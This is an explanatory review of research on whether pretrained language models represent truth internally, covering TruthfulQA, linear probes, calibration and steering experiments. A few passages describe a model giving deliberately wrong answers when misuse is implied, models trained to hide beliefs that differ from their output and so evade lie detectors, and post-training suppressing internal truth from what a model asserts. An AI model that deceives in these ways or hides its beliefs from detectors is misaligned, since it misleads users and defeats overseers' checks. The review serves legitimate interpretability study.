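# Truth tracking in pretrained language models before alignment training

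## What it means for a model to track truth

A language model is a neural network that, given some text, computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It tracks truth if an internal state or a probability it computes varies with whether a statement is true, across topics and wordings. If models do this, people could compare a model's output with its internal states, which would help most when they can't check the output themselves.

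Pretraining does not obviously lead a model to track truth. In this first and longest stage of training, the network learns to predict the next token of a huge collection of web pages, books, papers and code. The collection includes both astronomy and astrology, and the network does well when it gives high probability to the token that actually follows, whether or not the sentence is true. Cleaner sources do not remove the difficulty. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, point out that good textbooks deliberately include wrong answers and explain the mistakes, so a network that imitates textbooks well will sometimes continue a question with a wrong answer. On the other hand, true statements are consistent with one another, and most authors write about the same world, so a network that has to predict all of them might do better if it registers which claims are true of that world.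 Whether pretrained models track truth is therefore an empirical question.

### Base models and later training

Researchers call the network at the end of pretraining a base model. It only continues text, so given a question, it may produce an answer or five more questions in the same style. Post-training is all the training that follows. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the next-token objective but applies it to pairs of an instruction and a good response, and computes the loss only on the response. Preference training then makes the model more likely to produce outputs that people prefer, or that a reward model used in their place scores highly. Developers do this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. Many recent models also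 go through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

The line between base models and alignment training has blurred. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes an intermediate phase, midtraining, whose data often include code, mathematics and instruction-formatted text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI pretrained its open models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and then midtrained them on 100 billion more. The developers call the results base models, although they deliberately added instructions and worked reasoning to the midtraining data "to lay groundwork for post-training". In a test on an intermediate mix, adding this material raised the average base-model score from 48.8 to 50.7.

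Ordinary web text has also changed. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) compares Pythia, a family of research models trained on text from before chat-assistant transcripts were common, with OLMo 2, whose training data includes them. A truth-related finding in Pythia is therefore better evidence of what text prediction alone produces than the same finding in a 2025 base model.

### The TruthfulQA benchmark

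Much of the pessimism about base models comes from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark of 817 questions in 38 categories that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The questions are meant to elicit "imitative falsehoods", false answers that are likely under the training text. Larger models should give more of these answers, because they imitate the text better and so reproduce its misconceptions more faithfully. They should make fewer errors that come from poor learning, such as when GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123.

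TruthfulQA tests models on 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. Draft questions were tried on the largest GPT-3, and those it consistently answered correctly were removed, which left 437. The other 380 were written with that experience in mind but not tested on the model. An answer counted as truthful if it avoided asserting anything false, so "No comment" was truthful. The best model was truthful on 58% of questions and a human participant on 94%. Within a family, the larger models generally did worse. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one sixty times smaller. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

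Choosing questions that GPT-3 tended to get wrong could have produced part of this result. But GPT-Neo/J showed the same trend, even though it wasn't used to select the questions. Larger models also did better when Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, so size had not made the models worse at answering questions in general. The result concerns the models' output, so it doesn't show whether the activations of the largest GPT-3 represented the seven years of bad luck as superstition.

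The downward trend has not lasted. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, already found no such decline in Anthropic's models when the prompt listed the answer options before the model chose. *New improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, a 2025 follow-up by the benchmark's creators, reports that scores now seem to rise with scale even among base models, though it describes the trend for freely generated answers as uncertain. It also reports that base models still score well below chat models of equal general capability. Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, offers some support from 63 base models, with scores falling as small models grow and rising among larger ones. However, this is a single-author preprint that also makes far bolder claims, and its turning points, all at or below about 7 billion parameters, are hard to reconcile with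 the earlier GPT-3 results, which were worst at 175 billion.

The benchmark's true answers can also often be identified without seeing the question. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version with the question hidden. The benchmark's developers replaced that version with pairs of one true and one false answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) then separated the new pairs with 68.9% accuracy, again without the question, using six features of style such as length, hedging and the number of negations. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Some of that difference is natural, since "no" is often the right reply to a misconception. But it means that any classifier fitted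 to true and false answers, including one fitted to a model's internal states, can succeed by learning how true answers are worded.

### Activations and probes

As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers computes a vector of numbers for each token, often thousands of numbers long. These vectors are the activations. To look for truth in them, a researcher collects statements of known truth value, runs each through the model, and saves the activation vector $h$ at some layer, typically for the last token. The model itself stays fixed. The researcher then fits a probe, a small classifier that is usually linear:

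$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $w$ is a vector of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe works on statements it was not fitted to, $w$ is a candidate truth direction, a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate. A working probe shows that the information can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Researchers test whether the model uses it by steering, which means adding a vector such as $w$ to the activations during a run and seeing whether the output changes.

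The usual metric for a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that scores every true statement above every false one gets 1.

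### Calibration

The other place to look is the model's probabilities. A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with how often it is right, so that of the answers it gives 70%, 70% are correct. The standard summary is expected calibration error (ECE). Sort $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the answers:

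$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

An invented example with 100 answers in three bins:

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 20 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 60–80% | 30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 80–100% | 50 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

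The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.07, and this model is overconfident in every bin because its confidence always exceeds its accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that ECE depends on the bins. It also depends on what counts as confidence, since a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when the percentages it writes out are not, or the reverse.

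A forecaster with no information can also have a low ECE. If half the statements in a set are true and the forecaster gives each one a 50% chance of being true, all the forecasts fall in one bin. The average confidence and the share of true statements in that bin are both 0.5, so the ECE is zero, even though the forecasts do not distinguish true statements from false ones. The AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance, because every pair of one true and one false statement is tied and ties count as half.

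A forecaster can also separate true statements from false ones and still be badly calibrated. One that gives every true statement 99% and every false one 98% has a perfect AUROC of 1 and an ECE of 0.485. It tracks truth, but its percentages are useless as they stand. Calibration is therefore evidence of truth tracking only when paired with a measure of discrimination. The Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, is sensitive to both poor calibration and poor discrimination. The forecaster who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, which is no better than chance.

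### Three readings of the evidence

If a probe on a base model reaches a high AUROC on topics it was not fitted to, one interpretation is that the model represents truth. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark defend this view in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), and *Truth is Universal* (2024) also supports it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) followed Marks and Tegmark's procedure, fitting a probe to a base model's activations on plain statements, and found that it generalized well to other datasets. But the same paper acknowledges that such probes "may track coherence or likelihood" rather than truth.

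That concession is the second reading, on which the model represents what is plausible or what is frequent in text. Chan and colleagues give a reason to expect this. They argue that pretraining rewards likely continuations and that correct ones are a by-product. Their argument is about output on reasoning tasks, so applying it to activations takes a further step. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann raise empirical and conceptual objections to probing itself in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024).

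Frequency, plausibility and truth are different things. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) gives the example of "a person breathing", which is more plausible than "a person dying" but less likely to appear in a corpus, because people rarely state the obvious. A plausible claim can also be false, such as the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

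The best direct evidence for the second reading comes from *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026). It built three datasets in which truth conflicts with a property that normally accompanies it, such as how likely a response is or whether it complies with an instruction. Many existing lie-detection probes tracked that property instead of truth. This counts against the probes more clearly than against the models, since a probe can't learn to distinguish truth from likelihood if the two coincide in the data it is fitted to. Work on grammar suggests that truth and likelihood may be separable inside a model. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) fitted probes to plausible sentences and tested them on implausible ones, where they lost only a little accuracy.

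On the third reading, the model represents what a given kind of speaker would say. The training text includes writing by physicists, novelists and astrologers, and a network can predict the next word more easily if it represents which kind of author is writing. Defenders of the persona account hold that what looks like a representation of truth is really a representation of a reliable kind of author. Base models do seem to represent kinds of speaker. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) extracted a direction associated with the assistant character from two post-trained models and added it to the activations of their base versions. The base models' completions then tended to take the perspective of helpful kinds of people. This makes the third reading possible, but it doesn't show that a truth probe detects the kind of speaker.

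The sentence "smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck" distinguishes three readings of what a model represents. If the model represents truth, the sentence should be on the false side in every context. If it represents frequency, the sentence should be near the true side, because people repeat it so often. If it represents what the speaker believes, the sentence should be on the false side in an encyclopedia entry but on the true side after the text introduces a superstitious speaker.

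### Tracking truth and telling it

Truthfulness, the disposition to assert what is true, is separate from truth tracking. By Lin and colleagues' definition, a model that answers "No comment" to everything is perfectly truthful, even if it doesn't track truth. A model can also track truth without being truthful. Researchers at Anthropic use a test in which their model Claude Sonnet 3.7 gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the prompt implies that the user means to misuse the answer.

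Later training could therefore change how a model's truth tracking affects its answers in several ways. Training would *expose* truth tracking if the base model already separated true from false internally and post-training connected that separation to the output. In that case, a probe would perform equally well before and after post-training, while the accuracy of the answers would rise towards the probe's. Training would *suppress* truth tracking if the separation remained but stopped governing what the model asserts. A probe would then still separate true from false, while the answers would become less accurate.

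Suppression is hard to rule out with current tools. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that conflict with their output. Every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A probe that finds nothing in such a model may therefore have missed a hidden belief.

Later training would *distort* truth tracking if it changed the model's internal states or probabilities so that they followed truth less closely or on a distorted scale. The clearest sign is that ECE rises on the same questions while accuracy stays the same or improves. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 documented such a change after RLHF. Outsiders mostly have to measure this themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6,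 and found no calibration figures in any of them.

Base models learn grammar from prediction alone. They may learn truthfulness the same way, as part of learning how people use a language, since people mostly assert what they take to be true. Alternatively, developers may have to train it separately. TruthfulQA's creators lean towards separate training. They divide a score on the benchmark into background knowledge and "truthful orientation", and they credit post-training with much of the second. The gap between base and chat models of equal capability supports their view. The rise in base-model scores with scale is harder to explain, because it could come from greater knowledge, a habit of truthful assertion learned with the language, or instruction data included in midtraining.

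## Truth directions in the Llama base models

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a truth direction in LLaMA, Meta's family of openly released models. The first version of the paper covers LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-2-13B, which each have 13 billion parameters, and a 2024 revision covers LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion. All of these are base models. Their names in the paper lack the "chat" that marks Meta's post-trained versions, and a sample command in the *geometry of truth* code repository also uses plain "llama-2-13b". So instruction or preference training can't explain probe results on these models.

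### Simple statements

When a probe fails, the model may not track truth. But it may also lack the fact in question, or the sentence may be ambiguous, or the label may be wrong. Earlier researchers had fitted probes to deliberately misleading questions and to confusing statements, which left all of these explanations open. Marks and Tegmark wanted statements that nobody disputes, that have only one meaning, and that the models would probably understand. Their main datasets fill in templates:

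| Dataset | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,496 | The city of Zagreb is in Japan. (false) |
| Spanish translations | 354 | The Spanish word 'imaginar' means 'to imagine'. (true) |
| Larger than | 1,980 | Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven. (false) |
| Smaller than | 1,980 | Eighty-eight is smaller than ninety-five. (true) |
| Negated cities | 1,496 | The city of Kalininskiy is not in Russia. (false) |
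| Negated translations | 354 | The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'. (true) |

They also took care that the wording would not reveal whether a statement was true. Each city appears once with its own country and once with a wrong one. They drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements, because otherwise a sentence ending in "China" would have been true more often than not. Marks, who speaks Spanish, checked the translations by hand and deleted words with several good translations. The number comparisons use only numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, because LLaMA-13B represents the sizes of numbers on an uneven scale, and differences in size would have dominated the plots if the range were wider.

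The datasets use simple, uncontroversial facts, such as the location of Zagreb, so truth in them coincides with what educated people believe. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot separate the two.

They read the activations at the full stop at the end of each statement. They chose this position after a patching experiment, in which they ran the model on a true and a false version of a prompt, copied activations from one run into the other, and checked which copied activations changed the output. In the 7B and 13B models, information about the whole statement collected at the closing punctuation. In the 70B model, this happened for a statement about cities but not for one about translations.

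True and false statements form separate groups when the activations for a single simple dataset are plotted along the two directions in which they vary most. Principal component analysis finds these directions without using the truth labels, so the groups are visible before anyone fits a probe. With more varied statements from other sources, the directions of greatest variation often reflect something else, such as sentence structure.

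### The difference-of-means probe

Marks and Tegmark introduced a probe that needs no training, which they call mass-mean probing. The steps are:

1. Run every labelled statement through the model, save its activation vector $h$, and subtract the average activation of the dataset.
2. Average the vectors of the true statements to get $\mu^+$, and those of the false statements to get $\mu^-$.
3. Take the difference as the candidate truth direction.
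4. Score a new statement by how far its activation lies along that direction.

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p(\text{true}) = \sigma(\theta \cdot h)$$

In this invented example, each activation has two numbers instead of thousands. Two true statements have activations $(5, 3)$ and $(-1, -3)$, and two false ones have $(-1, -1)$ and $(-3, 1)$. The averages are $\mu^+ = (2, 0)$ and $\mu^- = (-2, 0)$, so $\theta = (4, 0)$ and only the first number in each activation affects the score.

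This probe gets one statement wrong. The true statement at $(-1, -3)$ scores $-4$, which $\sigma$ turns into a probability of about 2%. The two true statements differ from each other along a diagonal, as they would if the model also represented some unrelated property (the size of the city, say) in a direction that overlaps with truth. For new statements of the same kind as the training data, the probe can correct for this overlap. It computes the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the activations around their own class averages and scores with $\theta^{T}\Sigma^{-1}h$ instead. In the example

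$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\theta = \left(\tfrac{20}{9},\, -\tfrac{16}{9}\right)$$

| Statement | Activation | Plain score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | (5, 3) | 20 | 5.8 |
| True | (−1, −3) | −4 | 3.1 |
| False | (−1, −1) | −4 | −0.4 |
| False | (−3, 1) | −12 | −8.4 |

All four scores now have the right sign. The corrected direction separates these statements better, but it's a worse estimate of the direction in which the model represents truth, because it tilts away from the unrelated property. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, tends to find the tilted direction. Marks and Tegmark prove that the logistic regression direction matches the corrected one on average if both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance. They use the uncorrected $\theta$ for new kinds of statement and for steering.

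### Transfer between topics

A probe that works only on statements about cities may have learned which cities go with which countries, so Marks and Tegmark fitted probes to one dataset and tested them on the others. Probes fitted only to number comparisons ("larger" and "smaller") labelled the Spanish translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy in the 13B and 70B models. This was true of the difference-of-means probe, logistic regression and contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no truth labels. Number comparisons contain no information about Spanish vocabulary, so the probes must have picked up something that both kinds of sentence share.

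Transfer improved with model size, and Marks and Tegmark accordingly limit their conclusion in the revised paper to say that models represent truth linearly "at scale". The probes also did better than a simple prompting method, which put a few labelled examples in the prompt and compared the probabilities of TRUE and FALSE as the next token. Marks and Tegmark were surprised by how poorly this method did. The models may track truth better than their answers show, but the method's accuracy depended heavily on which examples were in the prompt, so some of the gap may only reflect how hard it is to get a clear answer from a base model.

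Later work supports transfer between simple facts but has found limits. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, fitted probes to single statements in the Llama-3.1-8B base model and found that they also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", though less well for "or" on some topics. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tested sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe fitted to these sentences reached an AUROC of 0.82, but one fitted to lists of two cities reached only 0.57 on the five-city lists. Multi-step arithmetic caused similar problems. Poulis and colleagues studied only post-trained models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so these limits may not apply to base models. Still, the transfer that Marks and Tegmark found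 is best read as applying to facts a model can recall, and even there it weakens when the wording changes.

### Truth against likelihood

"The city of Paris is in France" is true, but it is also far more probable text than "The city of Paris is in Japan", so a probe that separates the two might be detecting only probability. To test this, Marks and Tegmark had LLaMA-13B generate 10,000 passages of ordinary text and ended each one with either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable. The passages make no factual claims worth checking, so a probe fitted to tell the two endings apart learns to detect likelihood, not truth. If the truth probes also detect only likelihood, this probe should label true and false statements about as well as they do.

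The likelihood probe did well on the Spanish translations, where truth and the probability of the text have a correlation of 0.95. It did worse than chance on datasets where the correlation is negative, most clearly the negated statements. "France" is probably still the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", but it makes the sentence false. The probe also did poorly on the number comparisons, where truth and likelihood are roughly unrelated. The models' activations therefore contain information about truth that the likelihood of the text does not provide.

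This is a good control, and it addresses the simplest version of the worry that models represent only what is frequent. It does not address whether they represent common belief, because the curated datasets contain no false statements that many people repeat, such as the claim that smashing a mirror brings bad luck. The result also does not validate other people's probes, many of which failed similar tests by von Klinski and colleagues.

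### Changing the model's verdict

Marks and Tegmark used steering to test whether the model uses the direction, which the results above do not show. Their prompt gives two Spanish translations, one labelled FALSE and one labelled TRUE, and then a new translation followed by "This statement is:". They recorded the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, averaged over many statements. They repeated the run on false statements while adding the probe's direction to a small group of activations that the patching experiment had identified. They scaled the direction so that adding it would shift the probe's output for the average false statement to its output for the average true one.

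They report the result as a normalized indirect effect (NIE). Let $D^{+}$ and $D^{-}$ be the average probability differences for true and false statements without steering, and $D^{-}_{*}$ the average for false statements with it:

$$\mathrm{NIE} = \frac{D^{-}_{*} - D^{-}}{D^{+} - D^{-}}$$

An NIE of zero means that steering had no effect, and an NIE of one means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. If the difference is 0.5 for true statements and −0.5 for false ones, an NIE of 0.85 means that steering raises the false ones to 0.35. Subtracting the direction is meant to make true statements look false, and its effect is measured by the same formula with true and false swapped.

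| Direction fitted to | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negated cities | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Larger and smaller than | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

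The paper's most striking result is in the top row, where a direction computed from sentences about cities almost completely reverses the model's true-or-false labels for Spanish translations. The second row shows that difference-of-means directions are preferred for steering because the logistic regression direction moved the 13B model's output much less, even though it labelled the translations about as accurately.

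In the bottom row, a direction fitted to likely and unlikely text pushed false statements towards TRUE nearly as well as the best truth direction, and better than the direction from number comparisons, though it is poor at labelling truth in general. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because all the steering tests used Spanish translations, where truth and likelihood almost coincide. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model bases its verdict on truth or on likelihood. The 70B results help somewhat to separate the two, since the likelihood direction scored only 0.27 at pushing true statements towards FALSE, against 0.95 for the truth direction. Steering on negated statements, where truth and likelihood diverge, would have tested this better.

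The later probing work covered here does not fill this gap. Bao and colleagues leave open whether models use the truth directions that probes find, and Poulis and colleagues did not analyse outputs. The steering result, even taken at face value, concerns a prompt that asks for a verdict. It doesn't show that the same direction controls what a base model asserts when it continues a text, so it is not evidence that the model is truthful.

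### Why "not" breaks a probe

A direction learned from affirmative statements often fails on negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann had reported this for other researchers' probes, and Marks and Tegmark saw it in their own data. At layer 13 of LLaMA-13B, the direction from false to true for statements about cities is roughly at right angles to the direction for negated statements about cities. The directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements are roughly opposite.

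"The Geometry of Truth" compares the truth directions for plain and negated statements about cities across the layers of LLaMA-2-13B. The two directions are opposite in early layers, then rotate to right angles and eventually line up. One possible explanation is that early layers compute something like how closely the city and country are associated, while later layers compute something that tracks truth in both kinds of statement. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated, and the plain statement linking them is true while the negated one is false. A probe trained only on the plain statements can't distinguish association from truth, which is why adding the negated versions to its training data improved its performance on other negated statements.

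Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler turned this into a formula in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They approximate the activation of statement $j$ in dataset $i$ as

$$\hat{a}_{ij} = \mu_i + \tau_{ij}\, t_G + \tau_{ij}\, p_i\, t_P$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average activation of dataset $i$, $\tau_{ij}$ is $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and $p_i$ is $+1$ for affirmative datasets and $-1$ for negated ones. The vector $t_G$ is a general truth axis, which points from false to true in both affirmative and negated statements. The vector $t_P$ is a polarity axis, which points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. Least squares gives both vectors from labelled data.

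A probe that sees only affirmative statements has $p = 1$ throughout, so it learns the sum $t_G + t_P$. On negated statements, true and false differ along $t_G - t_P$. Multiplying the two out gives

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2$$

so everything depends on which vector is longer. Take $t_G = (1, 0)$ and $t_P = (0, 2)$. The probe's direction is $(1, 2)$, and a true negated statement sits at $(1, -2)$ relative to its dataset's average. It scores $1 - 4 = -3$, while its false counterpart scores $+3$, so the probe gets every negated statement backwards. If $t_P$ shrinks to $(0, 1)$, both score zero and the probe can't separate them. If it shrinks further, the probe works. These are the opposite, perpendicular and aligned directions that Marks and Tegmark saw as they moved up the layers.

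Bürger and colleagues checked whether the axes generalized across topics by fitting them on five topics and testing them on a sixth. The general axis had an AUROC close to 1 on both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity axis had an AUROC close to 1 on affirmative statements but close to 0 on negated ones, where it almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Together the two axes accounted for more than 60% of the variation related to truth, but only about 10% of all variation in the activations. Adding statements with "and" or "or", and statements in German, did not reveal a third axis of similar importance.

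Most of these results come from the post-trained LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. Results in an appendix are similar for the LLaMA3-8B base model, so post-training did not create the two axes. The activations also contain information about truth that is specific to each topic. After Bürger and colleagues removed both axes from the Instruct model's activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it no longer worked on other topics. A probe's high score on one topic is therefore weak evidence that it has found a general truth direction, even if the model has one.

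The two-dimensional picture now looks like a snapshot of one stage in the computation. Bürger and colleagues read layer 12. Poulis and colleagues measured both axes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

- At layer 7 the polarity axis explains about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the general axis about 0.1.
- At layer 12 they explain about 0.33 each.
- In later layers the general axis takes over and the polarity axis fades.

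A probe fitted to plain statements about cities gets an AUROC near 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10, then recovers in the middle layers. The formula predicts this because the difference in squared lengths changes from negative to positive. The probe therefore fails on negation largely because it uses activations from layers that are too early, at least for simple facts in a model of this kind.

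Bao and colleagues instead attribute it to the model's capability. They fitted probes to affirmative statements on six topics and counted a topic as a success if the AUROC on its negated statements exceeded 0.5, a low bar. The Llama-2-7B base model succeeded on none of the six, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B on four, and Llama-3.1-70B on five. This fits the improvement with size that Marks and Tegmark found. But Bao and colleagues probed each model at only one layer. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, where the two axes are about equally strong in the Instruct version and a probe fitted to affirmative statements should generalize poorly to negated ones. The model might have succeeded on more topics a few layers later.

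### The random-weights control

An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, and a typical dataset has only a few hundred statements, so these linear probes can usually fit any labels, including random ones. Testing on held-out statements guards against this, but the probes might still succeed by using some feature of the sentences themselves that any large network would preserve.

Bao and colleagues checked by replacing the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones. They ran the network on statements about classes of animals, such as "The giant anteater is a fish", took the activations at layer 12, fitted four kinds of probe on 70% of the statements and tested on the rest:

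| Probe | AUROC, random weights | AUROC, pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Small neural network | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Difference of means | 0.58 | 1.0 |
| Support vector machine | 0.50 | 1.0 |

The version of this dataset that Bürger and colleagues describe has 164 statements, which leaves about 49 for testing. With so few, a method that performs at chance (0.5) could easily get an AUROC of 0.58 by luck, so the score isn't evidence of weak success.

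This shows that the separation comes from pretraining, rather than from the probe alone or the untrained architecture. Llama-3.1-8B is a base model, so the separation does not need post-training.

The random-weights control shows that the probe reads something learned in pretraining, but not that this is truth. A network also learns from pretraining which words go together, what people commonly say, and what would appear in an encyclopedia. A probe that read any of these would show the same jump from 0.5 to 1.0. The probes were also fitted and tested on one narrow topic, so the control does not measure transfer. Other tests are needed, but Marks and Tegmark ran the likelihood control only on earlier Llama models. Bao and colleagues tested negated statements on Llama-3.1-8B itself, but their probes succeeded on only four of the six topics.

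The random-weights control also doesn't explain why predicting text would produce a truth direction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates one way this could happen, using a toy model trained on data that groups true statements together.

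## Whether truth directions survive rewording and new tasks

Most of these results rely on short, correctly spelled statements built from a few templates. "The city of Paris is in France" looks much like sentences that appear many times in pretraining data. A model that tracks truth should still separate true statements from false ones when the same facts are worded oddly or the topic is arithmetic or medicine. Nearly all the evidence on this comes from instruction-tuned models, so it bears on base models only indirectly.

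### Altered text

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements to look less like pretraining text, then measured how well probes could separate true from false. They added one to five random typos, inserted stray punctuation as often as every five characters, rearranged clauses like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and machine-translated statements into French and Spanish. They also negated statements and swapped the labels to match, which left the separation unchanged.

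One study fitted a new probe to each altered version of a dataset and tested it on other statements altered the same way. Suppose a probe fitted to clean text fails on misspelled text. The model may no longer separate true statements from false ones, or it may still separate them along a different direction that the old probe misses. A new probe fitted to misspelled text can find that direction, so if it fails too, the separation has probably weakened.

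To measure how unfamiliar a text is, they used perplexity, which is high when the model gives low probability to the tokens that actually occur. For a text of $N$ tokens $u_1, \dots, u_N$:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\right)$$

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to the two tokens of a text, the perplexity is 4, the same as if it had assigned 1/4 to each. Haller and colleagues checked perplexity on OLMo, whose training data is public. Statements with higher perplexity tended to contain sequences that were rarer in the data, with a correlation of −0.69 between perplexity and frequency.

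On simple true-or-false statements, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started with an AUROC of at least 0.96. It fell as perplexity rose, both for a linear probe and for a small neural network. It also fell for the model's own verdict, the probability it gave to "correct" when a prompt with six examples asked whether the statement was correct. The paper summarizes each fall as a slope, where a more negative number means a faster fall:

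| Model | Neural-network probe | Linear probe | Model's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B (base) | −1.45 | −0.79 | −0.07 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −1.37 | −0.84 | −0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | −1.53 | −0.98 | −0.37 |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.08 |

Of the ten models Haller and colleagues tested, only OLMo 7B is a base model. Probes on it lose accuracy about as fast as probes on its instruction-tuned version, so post-training doesn't seem to have caused the brittleness in this pair.

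The slopes measure how fast AUROC falls, not how many points it loses in total, and they are hard to compare between models because the perplexities are computed separately with each model. A flat slope can also mean that true and false statements were poorly separated to begin with. That may be why the OLMo base model's result hardly changes, and it also makes Gemma's slope of exactly zero suspicious.

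The fall also appeared on three question-answering benchmarks, and for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it was steepest on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The fall was not reliably smaller for familiar subjects. World history started with lower perplexity than sociology but had a steeper slope (−2.04 against −0.57), though its questions were also about ten times as long.

### Brittle knowledge or hard reading

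Haller and colleagues conclude that models judge whether a statement is true by its superficial resemblance to their training data. But a model that tracked truth perfectly in clean text would also do worse on text with typos. A single typo can turn "Tehran is in Iran" into "Tehran is in Iraq", which is false but still labeled true. More often a typo garbles a name, and even a person who knew every capital city would have to guess which one the writer meant.

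Asking the model to restore the original sentence could separate the two explanations. If it succeeded and a probe still failed on the altered version, the knowledge would be brittle. Haller and colleagues did not run this test, but they did repeat the analysis on MMLU questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly in their original form. The slope was about as steep (−0.67, against −0.53 for all questions), so the model's ignorance of the answers can't explain the fall. The model could still have misread the altered questions.

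The Yoda sentences are better evidence for the paper's conclusion because every word is intact and people can read them with little trouble. The drop in separation was consistent with their perplexity. The translation result is harder to interpret because separation fell sharply without a measurable rise in perplexity, so by the paper's measure the translated text was no less familiar than the original. Translation errors may account for some of the drop.

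Part of the drop in probe accuracy may also come from where the probes read the activations. In the 70B model, the neural-network probe lost accuracy about four times as fast as the model's own verdict. The model computes its verdict from its activations, so some of the information the probe lost must have been available elsewhere or become available once the model was prompted for a verdict. Haller and colleagues chose the best layer on clean text and kept it for altered text, although a model may need more layers to work out a garbled sentence. They also read activations only at the final token, whereas *LLMs Know More than They Show* found that information about truthfulness is concentrated in specific tokens.

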